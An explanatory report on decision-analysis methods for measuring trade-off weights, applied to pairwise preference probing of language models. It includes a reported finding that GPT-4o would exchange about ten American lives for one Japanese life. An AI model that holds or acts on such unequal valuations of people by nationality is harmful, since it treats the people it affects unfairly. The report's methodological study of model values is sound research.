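# Measuring how language models weigh competing values with methods from decision analysis

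## What a trade-off weight means and how people are asked for one

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose well when no option is best in every respect. Its practitioners describe options by the attributes on which they differ, such as cost, delay or privacy. They ask the people responsible for the decision how much of one attribute they would give up for a gain on another, then turn the answers into numerical weights. The book manuscript *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets out the theory and procedures.

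Researchers now ask questions of this kind of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A model that handles an office's records or benefit claims trades off privacy, speed and cost on behalf of people who may never learn of the choice. Those people have reason to want to know how much of one value the model would give up for another. They can't learn this from a ranking of its values, because "privacy before speed" describes both a model that would make one person wait to protect a record and a model that would make ten thousand people wait.

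### The additive value function

In an invented example, an agency is choosing between designs for a public-records system. Depending on the design, the system will expose 0 to 10,000 personal records, wrongly delay a benefit for 0 to 500 people, and cost £0 to £2 million. Each of these attributes has a range, which is the span from its worst level to its best.

A value function turns a design's three figures into one number, higher being better. The standard version, as Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, present it, is additive:

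V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the design's level on attribute i, and the function vᵢ converts that level into a score between 0 (the worst level in the range) and 1 (the best). The trade-off weight wᵢ is the amount added to the total score when attribute i improves from its worst level to its best. The weights sum to 1, so the total ranges from 0 for a design with the worst level on every attribute to 1 for a design with the best level on every attribute.

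Suppose an official at the agency judges that cutting exposure from 10,000 records to none is the most valuable of the three full-range improvements, and gives it 100 points. The official gives 60 points to cutting wrongful waits from 500 to none, and 20 to cutting the cost from £2 million to nothing. Dividing each score by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.556 for exposure, 0.333 for waiting and 0.111 for cost.

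These weights commit the official to specific exchanges. Assume for now that each vᵢ is linear, so that each additional record counts the same. Sparing all 500 people the wait adds 0.333 to V. Exposing r fewer records adds 0.556 × r/10,000, which equals 0.333 when r = 6,000. So 6,000 fewer exposed records exactly offset 500 people waiting, or 12 records per person. An indifference judgment is a statement of this form, giving the amount of one thing that exactly offsets a given amount of another. The same calculation gives a price of £1,000 per record and £12,000 per wrongful wait.

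The official can now compare two designs that each cost £1 million. Design A exposes 2,000 records and makes 300 people wait, while design B exposes 5,000 records and makes 100 people wait. A scores 0.633 and B scores 0.600, so A is better. The exchange rate gives the same result with less arithmetic. B makes 200 fewer people wait, which is worth exposing 2,400 records, but it exposes 3,000 more than A.

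Assuming that vᵢ is linear is convenient but often wrong. The usual way to find its true shape is to look for the halfway point, the level where improving from the worst level to that point is worth as much as improving from that point to the best. If the official puts the halfway point for exposure at 5,000 records, a straight line is adequate. If she puts it at 1,000, because the first leaks do most of the damage to public trust, then half the value of the whole range lies in the last thousand records. With straight lines on either side of that point, one wrongful wait is worth only 2.4 records when exposure is below 1,000 and 21.6 records when it is above. The weights are still 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111, so the exchange rate depends on the shapes of the vᵢ as well as the weights.

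### Why a weight belongs to a range

Suppose the engineers now find a fix, so that even the worst design exposes only 1,000 records. If we use straight lines again and the official's values stay at 12 records per person, the full improvement on exposure covers a tenth of its old range. It therefore earns 10 points instead of 100, while waiting and cost still earn 60 and 20. The new weights are 0.111 for exposure, 0.667 for waiting and 0.222 for cost. Exposure has gone from the heaviest attribute to the lightest, even though the official cares about privacy as much as before.

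This is why the question "how important is privacy?" has no definite answer until someone specifies a range. Both 0.556 and 0.111 correctly describe the same official. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, says the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important is ill-formed. The question of how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives on average does have an answer. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, write that setting weights in an additive value function by asking whether one attribute is more important than another "makes no sense".

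A family buying a car should give safety a low weight if every car on the shortlist has about the same safety rating, because safety then hardly helps them choose. They would make this mistake if they gave it a high weight because safety sounds like the most important consideration. The example comes from *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the Green Book, the British government's guidance on appraising public spending.

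The analyst also has to decide where the range comes from. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, distinguishes a local scale, whose end points are the worst and best of the options being compared, from a global scale, whose end points the analyst sets independently of the options. On a local scale, adding one very bad option is enough to change the weights. The exchange rate of 12 records per person stays the same when the range changes, and it is closer to what people want to know. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off this way, as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another.

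### When adding up is legitimate

An additive formula fits a person's preferences only if the trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others, a condition decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. In the records system, the official's preferences would violate this condition, and no single set of weights could describe them, if she accepted 12 exposed records per person when the system was cheap but 30 when it cost £2 million. Her trade-off might change in this way if spending £2 million forced the agency to close the hardship fund that supports people during a delay.

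With three or more attributes, and some technical assumptions, this condition is enough to guarantee that an additive function exists. With only two attributes, there is no third one to vary, so the theory needs a different test. Morton illustrates it with a buyer comparing larger, more expensive houses with smaller, cheaper ones. If she is indifferent between the houses in each of three suitably chosen pairs, the test requires her to be indifferent between those in a fourth. He also describes a buyer who would fail the test. She wants extra space when the house is cheap, because she has money left for parties, but when it is expensive the extra space only means more cleaning.

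Failures of independence are easy to find. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe independence as an almost universally accepted assumption, but they give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They also report a common reply, that such failures nearly always come from a poor choice of attributes. Sometimes better attributes solve the problem, as when a house-hunter who cares about a nearby swimming pool only if there is no park replaces both attributes with one, the opportunity for exercise. In other cases the analyst has to stop adding scores. Health economists multiply length of life by quality of life, because zero extra years are worth nothing, and a sum would still give points for good health.

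When a respondent hesitates in an interview and says "it depends", the Government Analysis Function tells analysts not to dismiss the answer, because it may mean that the attributes are not independent.

### Order and strength

Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, while cardinal information also includes the size of the differences between them. Smith and Dyer give the example of a newly qualified doctor who rates five cities where she might work: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Scores of 100, 99, 98, 2 and 0 would give the same order but would not preserve her judgment that moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Any transformation that keeps higher scores higher preserves the order. To preserve the comparisons between improvements as well, an analyst may only multiply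 every score by the same positive number and add a constant. The zero is therefore arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so we can't say that a design with a score of 0.6 is twice as good as one with 0.3.

Trade-off weights need cardinal information, meaning how much more one swing matters than another. If we know only that the official ranks the swing on exposure first, waiting second and cost third, her scores might be 100, 60 and 20, or 100, 99 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. One wrongful wait would then be worth 12, 19.8 or 0.4 records. In pairwise preference probing, a model says which of two outcomes it prefers, and an analyst fits one scale of utilities to many such answers. Each single answer is ordinal, since it gives the order of the two outcomes but not the size of the difference.

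People have long disputed whether strength of preference means anything. An observer can see which drink a thirsty person picks, but not how strongly she prefers it. Smith and Dyer, who wrote their paper as an argument between the two of them, quote the economist Mark Machina, who would answer a question about strength of preference "by asking what it meant". Dyer argues on practical grounds. He finds that people willingly compare improvements, and nearly all working analysts rely on these comparisons, often without noticing that this takes an extra assumption.

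The extra assumption, called difference independence, is that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Mutual preferential independence does not guarantee it. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a stretch of life at q × √l × u(c), where q is the quality of her health, l is the number of years, and u(c) is the value she gets from her yearly spending. Her trade-offs satisfy mutual preferential independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If asked which quality of health lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6, but the additive function needs 0.447. Starting from 50 years of life in each case, she would give up 40 to go from 0.2 to 0.447, and 40 to go from 0.447 to 1. If the analyst uses 0.6, the resulting formula can rank her options wrongly, and the analyst will see no sign of the error during the interview.

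### Swing weighting

The official's points in the records example came from swing weighting. A swing is a move from the worst to the best level of one attribute, and a swing weight is a trade-off weight that an analyst obtains by asking people to compare swings.

1. The respondent imagines an option with the worst level on every attribute. Here that is a system that exposes 10,000 records, makes 500 people wait and costs £2 million.
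2. She picks the one attribute she would most like to move to its best level. That swing scores 100.
3. She picks the next, and the next, until she has ranked all the swings.
4. She scores each remaining swing against the first. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
5. The analyst divides every score by the total, reads the result back and invites her to revise it.

Morton explains the first steps with a fairy tale. Someone is about to buy a house that costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures only 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to improve it but isn't sure how many wishes she can grant, so the buyer must rank the improvements. In Morton's example, the buyer ranks the swing in cost first, then scores the other swings relative to it, with closeness to the centre at 0.85, size at 0.50 and character at 0.30.

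Ranking comes before scoring because, according to the Government Analysis Function, people tend to give the same order when asked again, while their direct ratings of strength are less repeatable. Step 4 is the hardest because people must give a number for how much more one hypothetical improvement matters than another. That number is a judgment of strength, so the doubts about such judgments apply to it, including those about difference independence.

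### The trade-off method

Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off method derives the same weights from indifference judgments, without asking respondents how much more one attribute matters than another. The respondent compares two options that differ on only two attributes, and the analyst adjusts one option until the respondent has no preference between them.

For the records system, the analyst might hold the cost fixed and offer a choice between a system that exposes no records but makes 500 people wait, and one that exposes 10,000 records but makes nobody wait. Suppose the official prefers the system with no exposure. The analyst then raises that system's exposure to 1,000 records, then 2,000, and so on. If the official becomes indifferent at 4,000, she considers 4,000 exposed records with 500 people waiting as good as 10,000 exposed records with nobody waiting. On a linear scale from 0 for 10,000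 exposed records to 1 for none, 4,000 records score 0.6, so the weight on waiting is 0.6 times the weight on exposure. In a second comparison, between exposure and cost, she might become indifferent at 8,000 records, which makes the weight on cost 0.2 times the weight on exposure. Since the three weights sum to 1, the weight on exposure is 1/1.8, or 0.556, and the weights on waiting and cost are 0.333 and 0.111. With n attributes, the analyst needs n − 1 such comparisons.

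The calculation requires the shape of v for the attribute being adjusted, which can be worked out from further indifference judgments without asking people to rate how strongly they prefer anything. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office who would accept 5 more minutes of commuting if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he wants a rise to 88% for the same 5 minutes. The two increases are therefore worth the same to him, so the curve for client access flattens as the share rises.

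In return, the respondent has to work harder. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that people hold indifference judgments less firmly than preferences, and that invented options are harder to picture than real ones. When each question builds on the previous answer, an early error carries into later results. The attribute being adjusted must also vary in fine enough steps for an exact match to exist. An analyst can raise exposure by a hundred records at a time, for example, but can't make small changes to a yes-or-no attribute such as whether a house has character.

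### Direct importance rating

The quickest method is to ask for the weights directly. The respondent rates each attribute's importance, usually from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100 (Wolny, 2025, *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*), and the analyst divides each rating by the total. The respondent doesn't compare options or give anything up. This takes n questions for n attributes, while a version of swing weighting takes 2(n − 1), according to *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, a narrative review. For the records system, that is three questions instead of four. The saving is small, and the review rates the risk of bias as "high" for direct rating and "moderate–high" for the swing version, though these grades rest partly on the reviewers' own judgment.

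The more basic problem is that the question mentions no range. Suppose the official rates privacy 9, prompt payment 7 and cost 4, which gives weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If the analyst applies these weights to the original ranges, one wrongful wait is worth about 15.6 exposed records. If exposure can reach only 1,000 records, the same ratings make it worth about 1.6 records. The official didn't say which range she meant, and quite possibly had neither in mind. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, write that importance weights have no mathematical definition.

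Parnell and Trainor, who taught systems engineering at the US Military Academy at West Point, found that students who said they understood swing weights still went back to rating plain importance as soon as they met an attribute they thought they knew. To prevent this, they used a grid with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side, so that anyone placing an attribute had to consider both.

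## Checks for consistency, and how people do on them

Two comparisons determine three weights that sum to 1, so an official who answers only two questions can't contradict herself. She would get a consistent set of weights even if she made up her answers. Swing weighting and the trade-off method can both stop at this minimum of n − 1 judgments for n weights, and they usually have no numerical index of inconsistency, as Rezaei (2026) points out in *Best-Worst Method*.

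To check whether the answers are coherent, an analyst has to ask more questions than it takes to estimate the weights. Answers are coherent if one value function can reproduce all of them, apart from random noise.

### Four checks on the records system

The range check repeats the swing questions with a different range. The official scored the swings on exposure, waiting and cost at 100, 60 and 20. Suppose the engineers now guarantee that no design will expose more than 5,000 records. With straight-line value functions, the swing on exposure is half as large, so its score should fall to 50 while the others stay at 60 and 20. Dividing by the new total of 130 gives weights of 0.385, 0.462 and 0.154, and one wrongful wait is still worth 12 records. If the official still gives exposure 100 points, her answers imply that a wait is worth only 6 records, even though her view of privacy hasn't changed.

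The chain check uses indifference judgments. The official says that protecting 2,000 records is worth £2 million, and that sparing about 167 people a wrongful wait is also worth £2 million. To be consistent, she must value sparing those 167 people the same as protecting 2,000 records. Suppose she says 3,000 records instead. She would then consider it an even trade to expose 3,000 more records to spare the 167 people, another to let those people wait after all to save £2 million, and a third to spend the £2 million protecting 2,000 records. Together, these trades would leave her where she started, except with 1,000 more records exposed. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

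For the splitting check, the analyst divides an attribute into parts. Waiting might become 250 people waiting for housing benefit and 250 waiting for disability benefit. The two new swings together equal the old one, so their scores should add up to 60 and their weights to 0.333. The weights for exposure and cost should not change.

The method check compares ratings, matching and choice. In matching, the respondent fills in a missing number that makes two options equally good. For example, design B exposes 5,000 records and makes 100 people wait, while design A exposes 2,000 records. The analyst asks the official how many people A could make wait and still be as good as B, if the two cost the same. Her swing weights imply an answer of 350, because exposing 3,000 fewer records offsets 250 more waits. In a choice, she should therefore take A whenever it makes fewer than 350 people wait, and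 the actual design A makes 300 wait. But when she rated the attributes for plain importance, she gave them 9, 7 and 4. Those ratings imply a matching answer of about 293, and with them B wins by 0.605 to 0.600, so the agency would build a different system depending on how the analyst asked the question.

### Right order, wrong sizes

The analytic hierarchy process, a weighting method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, extends the chain check to all the attributes at once. The respondent compares every pair and says how many times more important one attribute is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Call that ratio aᵢⱼ. Perfect consistency requires aᵢₖ = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ for any three attributes. The analyst arranges the ratios in a square matrix and finds its largest eigenvalue, λmax, which equals the number of attributes n if the judgments are consistent and exceeds n if they aren't.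 The consistency index (CI) and the consistency ratio (CR) are then

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

CR = CI/RI

where RI is the average CI of matrices that someone has filled in at random. A CR of 0 means perfect consistency, and a CR of 1 is typical of random answers. By a rule of thumb, analysts accept judgments with a CR up to 0.1.

The official's swing scores are consistent. Exposure scores 1.67 times as much as waiting, waiting 3 times as much as cost, and exposure 5 times as much as cost, which fits because 1.67 × 3 ≈ 5. Suppose a colleague says that exposure matters 2 times as much as waiting (a₁₂ = 2), waiting 3 times as much as cost (a₂₃ = 3), and exposure 1.5 times as much as cost (a₁₃ = 1.5). Her answers all agree on the order, with exposure first, waiting second and cost third. But the first two imply that exposure matters 6 times as much as cost, which is four times what she said.

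With three attributes, λmax = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of a₁₂ × a₂₃/a₁₃. Here t is the cube root of 4, or 1.587, which gives a λmax of 3.217 and a CI of 0.109. Saaty's RI for three attributes is 0.58, so the CR is about 0.19, nearly twice the limit. The method still produces weights of 0.452, 0.359 and 0.190, but each ratio between them differs from the colleague's stated ratio by a factor of 1.59.

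An order can therefore be transitive, meaning it has no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when the magnitudes are inconsistent. An analyst who checked only for cycles would miss the inconsistency in the colleague's answers.

There is some reason to doubt the 0.1 limit. Had the colleague said 2.5 instead of 1.5, she would have passed with a CR of 0.07, even though her other answers implied 6. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, have a language model say which of two marking criteria is more important, and they code every verdict as the same ratio. If that ratio is 2, even three criteria in perfect order fail the exact test, because the first should be 2 × 2 = 4 times as important as the third but is coded as only 2 times. They therefore use the CR only as a relative measure of contradiction. Rezaei objects to using the 0.1 limit for the best-worst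 method, in which respondents compare each criterion only with the most and least important ones. For that method, one suitable set of limits on a nine-point scale runs from about 0.14 for three criteria to 0.37 for nine.

A low CR also doesn't show that a person considered ranges when judging importance. The official gave her importance ratings of 9, 7 and 4 with no range in mind, yet their ratios are perfectly consistent, since 9/7 × 7/4 = 9/4.

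### Choices from budgets

Economists can test consistency using only repeated decisions about how to spend a budget, with no judgments of importance or strength. Suppose the official has £10,000 a week for security audits, which protect records, and extra staff shifts, which shorten the queue. In the first week an audit costs £1,000 and a shift £2,000, and she buys 2 audits and 4 shifts. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys 4 audits and 2 shifts. Each week she could have had the other week's purchase for £8,000, so her choices reveal that she prefers each purchase to the other. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Under GARP, if her choices rank one bundle at least as high as another, directly or through a chain, she must never pick the second when the first would have cost less. Afriat's theorem, set out in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026),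 is that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced them. Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly choices fail. To calculate it, the analyst shrinks the budgets used to work out what else the official could have afforded until no contradiction remains. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which this happens, which is 0.8 here and 1 for choices that satisfy GARP.

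Language models did well on this test early on. Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, budget tasks in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. The average index exceeded 0.997 in every domain, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. However, the tasks had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and a wider set would create more chances for contradictions. Many utility functions can also fit the same choices, so a model can pass without revealing a precise exchange rate.

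### Weights that respond too little to range

People fail most of these checks to some degree, so a model that fails one may still do as well as people do. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied the range check most closely. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected eight studies of it and concluded that people adjust their weights too little.

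Von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index that expresses the adjustment people make as a share of the adjustment that theory requires. If γ is the attribute's weight before the range changes, λ* the weight it should have afterwards and λ the weight the respondent gives it, then

RSI = [λ/(1 − λ) − γ/(1 − γ)] / [λ*/(1 − λ*) − γ/(1 − γ)]

The range sensitivity index (RSI) is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. In the records system, halving the range should lower exposure's score by 50 points. If the other two scores stay the same, the index is the share of those 50 points that the official takes off.

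*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) compared two methods of measuring weights. One asked people directly for the ratios between their weights, which gives stated weights. The other used regression to estimate inferred weights from people's judgments of whole options. The index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34. Inferred weights came closer than stated weights to what theory requires.

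*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments with three methods. Direct importance ratings hardly adjusted to changes in range, while swing weights and trade-off weights made most of the full adjustment. The table applies the published indices to the official, for whom a full adjustment would mean a score of 50 and a rate of 12.

| Method and source | Index | Exposure's score after its range halves | Records per wrongful wait |
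|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating (Fischer) | 0.12 | 94 | 6.4 |
| Average of all results (von Nitzsch and Weber) | 0.34 | 83 | 7.2 |
| Swing weighting (Fischer) | 0.62 | 69 | 8.7 |
| Trade-off method (Fischer) | 0.63–0.78 | 69–61 | 8.8–9.8 |

Fischer proposed that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare values across attributes. Direct rating involves no such comparisons, while the trade-off method consists entirely of them. Even with the trade-off method, people's adjustment for the range fell short by 22% to 37%.

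Errors of this size can change a decision. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst scores the cheapest car 10 and the most expensive 0 and keeps the weight at 0.7, the cheapest car wins easily, though its only advantage is a saving of at most $200. The most expensive car wins if the weights are fully adjusted. The cheapest car still wins by a small margin if the weights are adjusted to an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weighting.

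Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found in two early experiments that people's weights hardly changed with the range. To explain this, they suggested that people answer from a general idea of how important an attribute is, based on the levels they consider plausible. This explanation fits later work by Beattie and Baron, who found no response to range in five of their six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which respondents couldn't connect with anything they knew, so they had only the range on the page to go by.

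Researchers disagree about the remedy. Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, reviewed much of the same evidence and advised analysts to stop using methods that rely on importance judgments. Monat calls that conclusion unfounded and would keep the importance weights, but fix the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the respondent has in mind. This approach did better than swing weighting on local ranges in two of Monat's three experiments and equally well in the third. It requires finding out what those levels are, and Monat concedes that nobody has yet confirmed that people have such scales in mind when they talk about importance.

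### Splitting an attribute

People predictably fail the splitting check by giving an objective more weight, at the expense of the others, when it is divided into more detailed parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found this effect in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Rezaei notes that it is strongest when people weight all the parts in one list without first weighing the broad objectives against each other.

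Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), suggest that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose the official moves only halfway to her true weights. With three attributes, she starts at 0.333 each and reports 0.444 for exposure, 0.333 for waiting and 0.222 for cost. If the analyst splits waiting in two, she starts at 0.25 each and reports 0.403 for exposure, 0.208 for each kind of waiting and 0.181 for cost. Waiting now has a total weight of 0.417, more than exposure, and a wrongful wait counts as much as about 21 exposed records instead of 15. The analyst can therefore change the weights she reports just by dividing the attributes differently.

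### Five methods for the same person

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) recruited 407 people over the internet, most of them students, for *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*. Each person named three jobs they might take and two to five attributes that mattered in a job, then weighted the attributes by five methods in random order. The methods were direct rating, swing weighting, the trade-off method, the analytic hierarchy process and SMART, in which the person gives 10 points to the least important swing and works upwards from there.

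All five methods put the same job first for 69% of the participants and gave the same full ranking for 56%. With only three jobs to rank, many different sets of weights would put the same job first, and the weights did differ between methods. The ratio between the weights of a person's two most important attributes averaged 1.2 to 1.6 with direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method, but 3.8 to 3.9 with the analytic hierarchy process on its usual 1-to-9 scale.

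Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen blame the way people use numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. In the analytic hierarchy process, the phrase "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on one version of the scale and 2.33 on another, yet participants used the phrases about equally often on both. They seem to have chosen the words and ignored the ratios. The researchers raise the possibility that people were only reporting a rank order in numerical form, in which case the relative sizes of the weights would mean little.

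Inconsistency also grew with the number of attributes. On a measure where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, answers to the trade-off questions averaged 0.15 with three attributes, 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. Only 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had said the attributes were equally important. A respondent can therefore get a perfect score on a consistency check without weighing the attributes against each other.

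### Choosing, matching and pricing

People's choices also differ from their matching answers, again in a consistent direction. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) showed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. If the official behaved this way, she might say that designs A and B are equally good when A makes 350 people wait, then choose A even when it makes 400 wait, because A is better on privacy.

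A follow-up, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended the comparison to other kinds of question. Judgments of which option is better, and how strongly it is preferred, favored the most important attribute, as choices did. Matching answers and money values favored it less, and ratings on a scale fell in between. So if a study of forced choices finds a heavier weight on a language model's leading value than a study of exact amounts does, that alone isn't evidence of a defect peculiar to the model, because people show the same gap.

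The best-known failure of the method check involves gambles. A 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50 both pay about $4.47 on average, but most people choose the first and put a higher price on the second. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between bets in pairs and later priced each bet separately. Students who chose the bet they were likelier to win often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, while a choice offers no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

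A more recent explanation is that some options are harder than others to compare with money. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) assumes that when people find a comparison hard, the price they give moves towards the middle of the possible prices. For the bet on $23.50, the middle is $11.75, far above the bet's average payout, so the price goes up. The bet on $4.75 is nearly the same as $4.75 in cash, so people price it more accurately, and any move towards the middle would lower the price.

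If this is right, valuing the bets in a different unit should remove the reversal, and it did. Shubatt and Yang had 151 people choose between low-risk and high-risk bets and also value each bet. Some participants gave the sum of money that was as good as the bet. Others gave the equivalent chance of winning $24, which is easier to compare with a long shot. In direct choices, people favoured the low-risk bets. Average money values favoured the high-risk bets, which is the classic reversal, but average values in chances of $24 favoured the low-risk bets. Another 152 people showed the same pattern with delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days against $27 in 750 days. The reversal appeared when they valued the payments in money today, but not when they valued them in days of delay. These are averages, so individuals may still have reversed, but the result means that an analyst can create or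 remove a contradiction by choosing different units.

People also contradict themselves when the same question is repeated. In another experiment, Shubatt and Yang asked people to pick the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer with known data use, and repeated some of the questions later in the survey. When one plan was better on nearly every fee, about 5% of repeated answers changed. When each plan had large advantages and disadvantages, more than 20% did. An analyst who tests a model also needs to measure how often its repeated answers change, because if each answer varies, a chain of three will rarely agree exactly, even if the same value function produced them all.

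## Forced choices between pairs of outcomes

Researchers usually measure what a language model values by pairwise preference probing, which fits a scale of utilities to thousands of the model's choices between two outcomes. They seldom ask the model for weights or matching amounts. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out a version of pairwise probing that later studies have copied. They reported that large models have coherent preferences over a wide range of outcomes, and that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The method is well suited to finding the order of a model's preferences, but a rate of ten to one needs stronger evidence because it specifies how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

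### How the method works

1. The researchers write a list of 500 outcomes, each a sentence long. Some are small ("You receive a kayak"), and others are vast, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth.
2. A prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only "A" or "B".
3. They usually ask each question ten times, with the model's settings allowing its answers to vary, and then ten times more with the two outcomes swapped. The share of answers that favour an outcome, across both orders, is the estimate of how often the model prefers it.
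4. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they don't ask about all of them. They start with a random selection, fit utilities to the answers, and then ask mainly about pairs whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have so far appeared in few questions.
5. They refit the utilities after each batch of answers.

The fitting uses a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome x has a mean μₓ and a standard deviation σₓ. On each question, the model behaves as if it drew one value from each curve and picked the outcome with the higher value. The chance that it picks x over y is then

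P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If x has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the square root is 1 and the model should pick x in Φ(0.8), or 79%, of answers.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of 23 models and checked whether the answers were coherent. They sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. The largest models' preferences did so in fewer than 1% of sets, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for every pair. The researchers also used the fitted utilities to predict each model's choices in comparisons left out of the fit. The predictions' accuracy rose steadily with model size.

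Newer models show the same orderliness. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three of the four domains they tested involved saving lives across different religions, nationalities or animal species, and the fourth involved political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the utilities predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the held-out choices, averaging 94.4%.

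However, both tests check only how outcomes are ranked, not how far apart they are. The official's colleague in the previous section gave answers with no cycles, yet two of them implied a ratio four times the one she stated. Similarly, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the outcome chosen, no matter how wrong the estimated gap between the two outcomes is.

### What a choice can identify

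Suppose a model helps run the records system from the first section and has to trade off exposure against wrongful waits. Its weights for exposure and waiting might be 0.6 and 0.4, or they might be 0.9 and 0.1. We ask whether it would rather cut exposure from 10,000 records to none or cut wrongful waits from 500 to none. It picks exposure in either case, because exposure has the larger weight in both pairs, so we can't tell which pair it has. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer. Yet the first pair makes one wrongful wait worth 13.3 exposed records, and the second makes it worth only 2.2.

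An evaluator can distinguish the two sets of weights by asking the model to choose between half of the exposure swing, from 10,000 records to 5,000, and the whole waiting swing. If the value functions are linear, a model with the first weights values the half swing at half of 0.6, or 0.3. This is less than the 0.4 for waiting, so it now picks waiting. A model with the second weights values the half swing at half of 0.9, or 0.45. This is more than the 0.1 for waiting, so it still picks exposure.

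We can estimate the weight as closely as we like by repeatedly halving the exposure swing. A model with weights of 0.9 on exposure and 0.1 on waiting also picks exposure when we offer a quarter or an eighth of the swing, but picks waiting when we offer a sixteenth. Its weight on exposure must therefore lie between 0.889 and 0.941, which makes a wrongful wait worth between 1.25 and 2.5 records.

Forced choices can therefore measure a trade-off if outcomes come in graded amounts and the model's answer switches at some amount. Many outcomes on the list of 500 are single events, such as getting a horse or the United States adopting a carbon tax. The model's answers rank these events, but there are no amounts to vary to find where an answer switches. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) builds graded versions of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes in 22 of their 30 categories. It arranges them in ladders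 of seven tiers, with each tier a stronger version of the one below, and keeps a ladder only if a judge model puts at least 95% of the pairs of tiers in the intended order. Choice experiments, covered later in this report, grade several attributes at once.

### When the answers hardly vary

The Thurstonian model also uses how often answers change to estimate how far apart two outcomes are. If a model picks x over y 60% of the time, the fit puts them close together, and if it picks x 95% of the time, further apart. With both standard deviations set to 1, a share of 90% implies a gap of 1.81, 99% a gap of 3.29, and 99.9% a gap of 4.37. But a researcher who gets the same answer 20 times out of 20 can't tell the last two gaps apart, or rule out a gap of 50.

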